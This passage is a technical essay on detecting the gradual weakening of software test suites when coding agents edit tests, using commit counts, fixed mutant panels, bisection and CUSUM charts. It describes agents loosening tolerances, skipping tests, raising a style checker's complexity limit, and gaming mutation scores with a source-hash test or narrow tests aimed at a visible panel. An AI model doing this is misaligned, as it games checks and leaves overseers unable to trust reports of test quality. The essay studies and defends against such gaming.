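This count misses many failures because agents usually run the tests before they commit, so the failures happen on the agent's machine and never reach the CI log. A script can recover them by running the previous commit's tests on the new production code. Any test that fails in that run but passes in its edited form should be counted. This method also finds loosened assertions and widened tolerances, but it misses new tests whose expected values were wrong from the start.

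### Ten commits to a web shop

Suppose the web shop has a feature that forecasts delivery times. One test requires the forecast to be within an hour of a known answer. The suite has 40 tests, and all of them run. Over the next ten commits, agents make these changes:

| Commit | Change | Tests collected | Tests executed | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | 40 | 40 | 1 hour |
| 1 | Adds gift cards and 4 tests | 44 | 44 | 1 hour |
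| 2 | Doubles the tolerance because new map data is noisier | 44 | 44 | 2 hours |
| 3 | Skips the refund test, which fails sometimes | 44 | 43 | 2 hours |
| 4 | Renames a label and regenerates the basket snapshot | 44 | 43 | 2 hours |
| 5 | Adds discount codes and 5 tests | 49 | 48 | 2 hours |
| 6 | Skips the currency test while a rate service is down | 49 | 47 | 2 hours |
| 7 | Changes the footer and regenerates the checkout snapshot | 49 | 47 | 2 hours |
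| 8 | Doubles the tolerance because a courier has changed its timetable | 49 | 47 | 4 hours |
| 9 | Restores the currency test | 49 | 48 | 4 hours |
| 10 | Adds an order history and 3 tests, and regenerates the account snapshot | 52 | 51 | 4 hours |

A reviewer of commit 10 sees the middle column of the next table. The right-hand column compares the same commit with the starting point.

| | Commit 10 against commit 9 | Commit 10 against commit 0 |
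|---|---|---|
| Tests executed | 48 to 51 | 40 to 51 |
| Original 40 tests still running | 39 to 39 | 40 to 39 |
| Age of the refund test's skip | 6 to 7 commits | No skip to 7 commits |
| Forecast tolerance | No change | 4 times as wide |
| Snapshots that differ | 1 | 3 |

The long comparison shows that the forecast test now accepts an error of up to four hours, although commit 10 looks like a modest improvement over the commit before it. Until commit 8, the test would have failed if a fault had made every forecast three hours late, but now it would pass. The long comparison also puts the changes to all three snapshots in a single diff, so one person can check whether the label, the footer and the order history explain every changed line.

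But comparing only commits 0 and 10 has a drawback too, because it misses tests that were turned off and restored in between. The currency test was off from commit 6 to commit 8, but the right-hand column doesn't show this because the test ran at both ends. The gap probably did little harm here, since the restored test will catch any currency fault that is still there. But if a project has many short skips, that is a problem, and it is visible only in the full history.

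### Why the usual figures can all rise

Teams often judge a suite by its number of tests, assertions per test, pass rate and coverage. In the web shop, all four could rise over the same ten commits. For example, the original 40 tests might have had 80 assertions in total, and the 12 new ones might have 3 each. The program might have grown from 1,000 lines to 1,200, with tests running 190 of the new lines and the skipped refund test leaving 10 old lines uncovered.

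| Figure | Commit 0 | Commit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 40 | 52 |
| Assertions per test | 80 / 40 = 2.0 | 116 / 52 = 2.2 |
| Coverage | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 980 / 1,200 = 82% |
| CI runs that pass | 88% | 96% |

The first three rise because the new features came with decent tests, though those tests don't cover refunds or forecasts. The pass rate (also an invented figure) rises because the suite got weaker. The flaky refund test no longer runs, and the forecast test hardly ever fails.

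The amount of test code also doesn't show how strong the tests are. In *On How Developers Test Open Source Software Systems*, Zaidman, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2007) found that coverage differed greatly between projects relative to their proportion of test code. Haque and colleagues calculated test-to-code churn, the number of changed lines in test files divided by the number in other files. The median ranged from 0.42 for Claude Code and Cursor to 0.87 for Copilot. This ratio shows how agents divide their edits between tests and other code, but a changed line counts the same whether it loosens or tightens an assertion.

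### What coverage hides over time

*A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution* (Hilton, Bell and Marinov, 2018) tracked coverage across 7,816 builds of 47 projects. In large projects, a single commit barely changes total coverage. In a project with a million lines of code, losing coverage of 100 lines lowers the total by only 0.01 percentage points, so many such losses can add up unnoticed.

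Total coverage can also stay steady while some lines gain coverage and others lose it. Hilton and colleagues looked at commits in which total coverage changed by less than 0.01 points, and every project had at least one where individual lines had gained or lost coverage. Some of these changes were harmless, caused by generated code or by tests that don't run the same lines each time. Total coverage can even rise when tests run fewer lines, if someone deletes enough untested code. A list of lines that have lost coverage is therefore more useful than the total.

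Tests can cover a commit's new code well while coverage of existing code falls. Hilton and colleagues found no correlation between how well tests covered a commit's own lines and whether that commit raised or lowered the coverage of existing code.

Coverage stayed roughly level or rose in eight of the nine projects Bailey and Cadar studied. In Redis, it fell from 60.7% to 51.5% over six years, mainly because no test ran most of the new code. This is dilution, and coverage does reveal it in such cases. Bailey and Cadar also report that the CI for the text editor Vim was set to tolerate coverage drops of less than 0.05%. A hundred drops of 0.04 percentage points would lower coverage by 4 points without CI flagging any of them. This didn't happen to Vim, whose coverage rose a lot, but a second limit based on the previous year's coverage would prevent it.

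### Matching counts to losses

| Kind of loss | Most useful count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened assertion | Exact share, for tests in both versions | Loosening a check that was already inexact |
| Wider tolerance | Cumulative change for each tolerance | Comparing less of the output |
| Skip or exclusion | Names of executed tests, and total test-days skipped | Tests that run but check nothing |
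| Hidden intermittent failure | Retries per passing run | Failures that a wider tolerance absorbs |
| Wrong snapshot | Snapshot updates per production change | Whether the stored output is right |
| Wrong expected value | Expected values edited as a test turns green | New tests that were wrong from the start |
| Stale test | None of these | The test, its result and its coverage may all stay the same |
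| Dilution | Coverage of new lines, and exact share in new tests | Weak inputs |

Staleness is the biggest hole in this table, because all the counts depend on someone editing a test or on a test behaving differently.

### Do the counts predict missed faults?

A falling assertion count is the warning sign with the best evidence. In *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Zhang and Mesbah (2015) kept every test in five Java projects and varied how many assertions remained. The number of assertions correlated with the mutation score at 0.93 to 0.98.

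Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, switched off a growing share of the test assertions in eleven Java projects but still ran the code inside them, so coverage could not change. The tests detected a smaller share of artificial faults in every project. In commons-cli, a library for reading command-line options, that share fell from 90.6% to 48.6% once all the assertions were off.

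The relationship also held between suites with different tests. Zhang and Mesbah built random suites from each project's tests and found correlations between 0.93 and 0.97. Suite size could explain much of that, since suites with more tests also have more assertions. But among suites with the same number of tests, those with more assertions still tended to score higher. All these suites came from a project's existing tests, so the result may not apply to assertions that agents add to raise a count. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) also reports that some assertions catch far more faults than others in the same suite, which makes totals a crude measure.

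The evidence for preferring exact assertions is fairly weak. Zhang and Mesbah compared types of assertion in the chart library JFreeChart, using samples of 100 assertions each. True-or-false checks did slightly better than equality checks, by at most about 2 points. One likely reason is that a line such as `assertTrue(a.equals(b))` looks like a loose check but compares two whole objects. A script that calculates the share of exact assertions has to count such lines as exact. Test inputs also matter. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 changes to program behaviour that no test caught, and half of them needed a new input rather than a stronger assertion.

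Many studies of assertions and real bugs concern assertions inside the program, which check its state as it runs, so they help less here than their titles suggest. *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) found that files with more assertions per line had fewer faults in two Microsoft components. *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Kochhar and Lo) describes an earlier study of C and C++ programs that found only a small effect. *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (Counsell, Hall and colleagues, 2017) examined test classes from two telecom systems. In one, 8.7% of methods were defective whether or not they had an assertion. In the other, 13.8% of methods with assertions were defective, compared with 11.2% of those without. These defects were in the test methods themselves, so the figures don't show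 what the tests would have missed.

*State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites a study that found the relationship between test coverage and bugs after release to be either non-existent or unclear. In *Test suite effectiveness metric evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that comparisons of measures of test-suite effectiveness often contradict one another.

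None of these studies tests the other counts. There is reason to link some of them to missed faults, since a skipped test can't catch anything, and tightening loose bounds raised mutation scores in the machine-learning projects that Xia and colleagues examined. But that doesn't establish how many test-days of skips, or how many snapshot updates, should worry a team. Researchers could validate the counts by calculating them each month for many projects and checking whether the projects whose counts worsen later let more regressions through.

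Until then, any fixed limit is a guess, and requiring agents to meet one could do harm. An agent that must keep the exact share above 80% can add trivial assertions, such as that 2 + 2 equals 4. It is safer to use the counts to choose which tests a person or another agent should read.

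## Measuring fault detection across versions

Measuring how many faults a suite has stopped catching requires running its tests against faults and getting results that can be compared from month to month. Ordinary mutation scores can't be compared this way because both the tests and the code change between measurements, and when the code changes, the mutation tool generates different mutants.

Suppose a suite kills 800 of 1,000 mutants in January. The table gives two invented versions of what happens by July.

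| | Killed | All mutants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| July, if the team has deleted an old module whose tests killed all 200 of its mutants | 600 | 800 | 75% |
| July, if the suite has lost 50 of its old kills and gained well-tested new code | 750 + 450 | 1,500 | 80% |

Deleting the module lowers the score by 5 points, although the remaining tests are no weaker. In the last row the score is unchanged, but the suite now misses 50 faults that it used to catch. A useful comparison has to keep either the code or the mutants the same.

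### Old and new tests on the same code

The most direct comparison puts the old tests and the new tests to work on the current program.

1. List the functions whose required behaviour is the same as it was at the earlier date. It doesn't matter if someone has rewritten their code.
2. Make two copies of the current program. In one of them, replace the tests with the old ones, including their fixtures and snapshots.
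3. Run both suites on the unmutated program and set aside any test that fails. Egashira and colleagues run each suite three times at this point, to remove flaky tests that would otherwise seem to kill mutants at random.
4. Mutate the listed functions and run both suites on every mutant.

With 300 mutants, the result might look like this:

| | New suite kills it | New suite misses it |
|---|---|---|
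| Old suite kills it | 210 | 24 |
| Old suite misses it | 36 | 30 |

The old suite scores 78% and the new one 82%, so there is no net loss. But the new suite misses 24 faults that the old one caught, and someone can review each one to decide whether it matters.

Goel and colleagues compared existing and agent-written tests in this way, but for single patches. The test files that agents edited killed 45.6% of the mutants before the edits and 79.7% afterwards. The old tests were at a disadvantage on new behaviour, so a check for erosion should cover only functions whose requirements haven't changed.

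In one study, 115 of 387 eligible tasks failed an initial validity check, mostly because of differences in the software environment. This suggests starting with more tasks than the measurement needs.

### Old tests that no longer run

After six months, some of the old tests will call functions that now have other names or arguments. The safest repair is an adapter that leaves the tests themselves alone. If an agent has renamed `delivery_fee` to `shipping_fee`, for example, two lines are enough:

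```python
# conftest.py, used only with the old tests
import shop
shop.delivery_fee = shop.shipping_fee
```

If an adapter won't work, someone has to change the call in the old test while keeping the inputs and the expected result. Automatic repairs don't always do this. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MuMuTestUp* from the Java project Sniffy, where the method `setInjectHtml` had been renamed `setInjectHtmlEnabled`. An existing repair tool deleted the line that no longer compiled, which removed one of the test's six checks. Their tool, which uses surviving mutants and uncovered lines to guide its repairs, updated the name and kept the check.

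Repairing the old suite by deleting tests would make it look weaker than it was and so hide a loss. If nobody can adapt an old test, it is better to exclude the functions that only that test checked from both suites' results, and to report how many functions this removes.

An old test that runs but fails needs a closer look, because the current program may be wrong. If the web shop's code multiplies by 1.01 instead of 1.10, and someone has changed the expected fee from 6.60 to 6.06 to match, mutation testing won't expose the edit. The old test will expose it immediately, unless it is automatically discarded for failing.

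### A fixed panel of mutants

Old tests take work to revive, so few teams would make this comparison every week. A fixed mutant panel is easier to repeat because it needs only the current tests. At a chosen date, the project saves a set of mutants that its suite kills, each as a small patch. Later, a script applies each patch to the current code and runs the current suite. After six months, the result might be:

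```
killed at the baseline          600
on lines rewritten since then   180
can be replayed                 420
still killed                    399
lost                             21    (21 / 420 = 5%)
```

The 180 mutants on rewritten lines count as neither kept nor lost. Dividing 399 by 600 would give 66.5% and make it look as if the suite had lost a third of its strength, but most of the other 201 mutants have no result.

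The closest published method comes from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, which reapplied the same mutations to later versions of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. It has two safeguards worth copying. The study counted a test's verdict only if the test first passed on the unmutated version, and it stopped following a mutant once its patch landed in a different function, which can happen when similar lines occur in several places. It also had a container image (a saved copy of the whole software environment) for each pull request.

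The share of mutants that drop out varies widely. In those three projects it was 9% to 17%, over typical periods of four to nine months. *Latent Mutants* (Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis, 2025) followed 10,383 mutants in 13 Java projects and lost 47.8% of them because developers had overwritten or deleted the mutated code. The share was about 1% in the date library Joda-Time and 86% in JacksonCore, which reads and writes JSON data.

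Mutants that drop out at different times complicate the arithmetic. Suppose that 500 mutants can be replayed after three months and the suite has lost 10 of them. In the next three months, developers rewrite the code under 100 of the other 490, and the suite loses 12 of the remaining 390. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, multiplies the share kept in each period:

```
share kept = (490 / 500) × (378 / 390) = 95.0%
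```

Tracking each mutant for as long as it can be followed makes use of every mutant, but it assumes that tests would have detected the mutants that dropped out as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because the code that agents rewrite most is probably also where they edit the most tests. The true loss may therefore well be larger than the measured one. Adding a batch of new mutants every few months keeps that code in the sample.

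### What the lost kills mean

Some lost kills don't indicate a weaker suite, because a change elsewhere has made the mutant harmless. For example, if the checkout page starts rejecting empty baskets, a mutant that mishandles empty baskets inside the fee function no longer affects anyone. Someone should therefore read through the 21 lost mutants, which are few enough to check by hand.

The panel can also catch stale tests, which none of the counts from the commit history can do. Say that the web shop keeps its free-delivery threshold in a settings file:

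```python
if basket.total() >= FREE_FROM:
    return 0
```

The panel contains the mutant that changes `>=` to `>`, which the test with a 50-euro order kills. If the shop lowers `FREE_FROM` to 40 and nobody updates that test, the mutant survives and counts as a lost kill. If the condition contained the number 50 instead of `FREE_FROM`, lowering the threshold would change that line, and the mutant would drop out of the panel because a simple patch could no longer apply it. Sohn and colleagues avoid some of these dropouts by matching parts of the program's syntax tree instead of whole lines.

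A panel of mutants that the tests killed at the baseline can only show losses, so measuring improvement requires a second panel of mutants that survived at the baseline. Sohn and colleagues tracked surviving mutants of this kind. Excluding those that developers overwrote, the projects' tests killed 364 of 5,420 (6.7%) within a year. Some of the rest were surely equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. Still, the figure supports the premise that lost strength comes back slowly, at least in human-maintained Java projects from before 2020.

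Neither set measures fault detection in new code, so to find dilution, a project still needs a fresh sample of mutants from the code it has added.

### Finding the commit

Because each lost kill has a date when it was still a kill, a binary search through the history can find the commit that lost it. Git automates the search with its `bisect` command, which checks out a commit halfway between a good one and a bad one, runs a script, and repeats with the half that must contain the change. For one mutant, the script could be:

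```sh
pytest -q || exit 125                     # fails without the mutant: skip this commit
git apply ../mutant-17.patch || exit 125  # the patch doesn't fit: skip this commit
pytest -q; result=$?
git apply -R ../mutant-17.patch           # restore the code
[ $result -ne 0 ]                         # killed is good, survived is bad
```

With 1,000 commits since the baseline, the search takes about 10 steps per lost mutant. For 21 mutants it takes at most 210 steps, and usually fewer, because one commit often accounts for several losses. The commit might contain a loosened assertion, a skipped test or, as with the free-delivery threshold, no change to any test.

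Bisection finds only the last step of a gradual loss, which can be misleading. If someone loosens the French, Spanish and Italian surcharge tests one after another, the suite still kills the mutant until the Italian test changes, so bisection identifies only that commit. If the panel also records which tests kill each mutant, the team gets some warning, because the number falls from three to two to one before the mutant survives. Recording this takes longer because the script can't stop at the first failing test.

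### Why not just take a fresh sample?

A fresh random sample is simpler, but it is too noisy to detect a small loss. If the suite kills 80% of all possible mutants, the score from a random sample of 400 has this standard error:

```
√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points
```

The difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a suite loses 5% of its kills, its kill rate falls from 80% to 76%. That drop is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

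The panel also has sampling error, because its mutants represent many others, but it measures the loss directly. With 21 of 420 kills lost, the standard error is about 1.1% of the kills, or 0.85 points of the score. Fresh samples would need over 4,000 mutants each time to match that. The panel needs fewer because it replays the same mutants, so differences between easy and hard ones cancel out.

### Replaying real bugs

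A project can add its own past bugs to the panel. For each bug the team has fixed, a script reverses the fix in the current code and checks whether the current suite fails. Leith undid fixes to check tests at the commits that introduced them, but a project can repeat the check as its code changes.

Most fixes arrive with a test, so the suite should catch nearly all the bugs at first, and even one miss is worth investigating. Suppose the web shop has 40 past bugs and the script can still reintroduce 28 of them. If the suite catches 27, maintainers can use bisection to find out what happened to the other one. The main weakness of this method is the small number of bugs. Even if the suite caught all 28, the true share of bugs it has stopped catching could be as high as 10%.

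Real bugs are worth including because some have no counterpart among mutants. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For each bug, they mutated the lines changed by the fix and looked for a mutant that survived the old tests but not the tests that came with the fix. They found one for 1,043 bugs (70%). They inspected 50 of the rest and found 23 that no obvious mutation operator could have imitated, such as subtle configuration mistakes.

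### Detecting a slow decline

A project that measures its suite's fault detection every week needs a rule for when a decline is cause for concern. An alarm that goes off when the score drops 2 points or more in a week would miss a steady loss of 0.4 points a week, which would take a suite from 80% to about 59% in a year.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls from a fixed baseline. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, recommends such charts for small shifts because they combine information from several samples. The formula is:

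```
S(0) = 0
S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + baseline - allowance - score(t))

alarm when S(t) is above the threshold
```

The allowance is a small shortfall that the chart ignores, and the `max` stops good weeks from building up credit against later bad ones. With a baseline of 80, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the steady decline looks like this:

| Week | Score | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
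|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | -0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 78.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 77.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, when the score has fallen by 2.4 points.

### False alarms and new baselines

Those scores have no random error. With fresh samples of 400 mutants, each score would have a standard error of 2 points, and the settings above would be much too sensitive. By a standard approximation, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 27 weeks even if the suite never changed.

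The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift the chart is meant to detect, and gives half a standard error, which would be 1 point here, as a common default. With that allowance and a threshold of five standard errors, or 10 points, false alarms would occur about once every 18 years. The chart would respond more slowly, though, and the steady decline would trigger the alarm in week 10, at a score of 76.

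An error in the baseline does more damage because it adds up week after week. If the suite's true score is 78 but the first sample happened to give 80, the original settings produce a false alarm after about four weeks. The baseline should come from a much larger sample or from the average of several weeks.

A fixed panel of mutants avoids most of this trouble. The chart can track the share of replayable mutants that the suite still kills, starting from a baseline of 100, with flaky tests as the main source of noise. A drop persists until someone restores the lost kills, so even a single drop of 1 point would set off the alarm in week 11.

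The team sometimes has to reset the baseline, for instance when it has investigated a loss and decided to accept it. But routine resets would bring back the moving reference point. If the team resets the chart after every alarm and the score keeps falling by 0.4 points a week, it will approve five losses of 2.4 points in 30 weeks, and the score will go from 80 to 68. A second limit, measured from the original baseline, prevents this, as does a rule that each reset must list the lost mutants and the reason for accepting them.

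Some teams that let agents run a codebase already monitor trends in a simpler way. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes two systems in which agents choose, build and merge changes in a continuous loop. The loop warns its operator when a quality measure declines three or more rounds in a row. This rule would work reasonably well for a panel, but not for noisy samples. If scores vary purely at random, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in falling order, so weekly samples would produce about two false warnings a year.

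### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Large companies have made mutation testing feasible by not computing a score for the whole codebase. Google has about 2 billion lines of code and runs over 500 million tests a day, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), so mutating everything is impractical. Its system mutates only the lines a developer has just changed, makes at most one mutant per line, and skips code such as logging. Reviewers see up to seven surviving mutants per file next to the proposed change. Petrović and colleagues explain that Google computes no mutation score, partly because developers would find it hard to act on.

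In six years of data covering almost 15 million mutants, the more often developers of a file had seen mutants, the more tests they wrote and the fewer new mutants survived (the correlation with survival was -0.50). Files in projects that used only coverage showed no such growth in testing. Google didn't assign projects at random, so other differences may have contributed, but the results are decent evidence that a suite can get stronger over years of changes when people regularly see what it misses.

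However, this design would miss much of the erosion described so far. A commit that only loosens a test changes no production code, so there is nothing to mutate. A project that copies Google's approach should also mutate the functions that an edited test checks.

Google found that tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them, so a panel can be smaller if each mutant is on a different line, with 420 mutants spread over 420 lines. If the relevant tests take 30 seconds per mutant, replaying that panel takes 3.5 hours of machine time, so a project could easily do it one night a week.

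Meta uses mutants mainly to produce new tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a few faults that resemble past privacy bugs, then writes tests to catch the ones that existing tests miss. The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes, and engineers at two trial events accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. Almost half of the 571 added no line coverage, so a team judging tests only by coverage would have discarded them.

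*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for individual code changes, looking for tests that pass on the previous version and fail on the new one. It runs overnight on spare capacity and concentrates on risky changes. The team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Such tests can catch regressions that a weakened permanent suite misses, but nobody keeps them afterwards, so they don't strengthen the suite.

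Language models can also write mutants aimed at the gaps in a particular suite. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that these take more computing time per mutant than an ordinary tool's, but leave people fewer useless ones to review. They are good for finding missing tests but not for measuring a trend. If the model chooses new mutants each month because the current tests miss them, the kill rate depends on how well the model chooses.

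### Mutation testing in an agent-built application

Smaller projects can do some of this too. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler (2026) describes rebuilding an internal dashboard for chat statistics from scratch with coding agents. The agents wrote all the tests, and she checked little except the coverage and the running application. She then used mutation testing to find out how good the tests were.

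One file had 100% statement coverage, but 13 of its mutants survived. It had no unit tests. A large acceptance test happened to run its code without checking what the code did, and a fault there could have broken a graph on the page. An agent helped greatly in turning the list of surviving mutants into a plan for better tests.

Böckeler started incremental mutation runs by hand because running them continuously would have taken too much computing power. Other checks, including reviews of security, data handling and modularity, ran repeatedly at a slower pace to find problems that build up over time. The modularity review found serious problems that had accumulated while nobody was running it. A panel replay would fit into the same slow cycle.

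Her account also shows what can happen when agents are allowed to change limits. A style checker enforced maximum values for things like file length and complexity, and its messages let agents raise a limit slightly if restructuring the code seemed unnecessary or impossible. The agents often raised the complexity limit, although they suggested good ways to simplify the code when she pressed them. They didn't do this with any other limit. She later discovered that the complexity rule was the only one without her added guidance, so the agents had not been told that increases should be rare.

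This is one developer's experience with one application, but the explanation is plausible and the remedy is easy to apply. If a project sets a minimum mutation score, its instructions should specify when an agent may lower it. Keeping the minimum where agents can't edit it would be safer still.

### When agents aim for the score

Agents can raise mutation scores very effectively when asked. In *Testuary*, Kammler and Sobania (2026) let an agent see which mutants survived and revise the tests until few were left. The average score on their benchmark rose from 82.9% to 98.6%. Model developers have started to train for similar goals. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a reward that depends partly on whether an agent's tests detect faulty versions of the program, and *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards tests for killing additional mutants.

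This is mostly good news, since the honest way to kill more mutants is to write better tests. But there are shortcuts. The following test kills every mutant of the delivery function:

```python
def test_delivery_fee_source():
    source = inspect.getsource(delivery_fee)
    assert hashlib.sha256(source.encode()).hexdigest() == EXPECTED_HASH
```

The test compares the function's text with a stored fingerprint, so any edit makes it fail, even a harmless one. It checks nothing about fees. Kammler and Sobania's tool removes tests that detect source code changes in similar ways.

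The panel can also become misleading if agents can see it. Suppose the 21 lost mutants represent 500 lost kills among 10,000 possible mutants. An agent that receives the list can write 21 narrow tests and return the panel to 100%. The suite will still miss about 479 mutants that it used to kill, and the panel will no longer show the loss.

The solution is to hide at least part of the panel. A project could keep the patches in a separate repository that its agents can't read, and split them at random into two halves. Agents may see the lost mutants from the open half and use them for repairs, while the project uses the hidden half only for measurement. If the open half recovers to 100% while the hidden half stays at 95%, the agents have fixed the examples but not the underlying weakness. If someone reveals a hidden mutant, the project moves it to the open half and replaces it with a new one.

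Roy's system applies a similar separation to new features. The agent that builds a feature writes instructions for trying it out, and a different agent follows them without seeing the code or the original task. Roy introduced this after a service that had passed 38 unit tests turned out not to work at all. The failure had gone unnoticed because nobody had started the service and sent it a request.

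Agents can usually repair a weakened suite without knowing which hidden mutant it missed. The commit that bisection finds shows which test or behaviour changed, so an agent can restore the old check. Agents can also guess hidden mutants, since the common operators are public knowledge, but an agent that anticipates a change from `>=` to `>` and writes a proper test for the boundary has made the suite stronger. Past bugs are harder to guess, provided that agents can't look them up in the commit history.

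Hiding the panel doesn't stop tests that react to any change in the source, but harmless edits can expose them. A script can rename a local variable or add a comment, run the suite, and list every test that fails even though the program's behavior hasn't changed.
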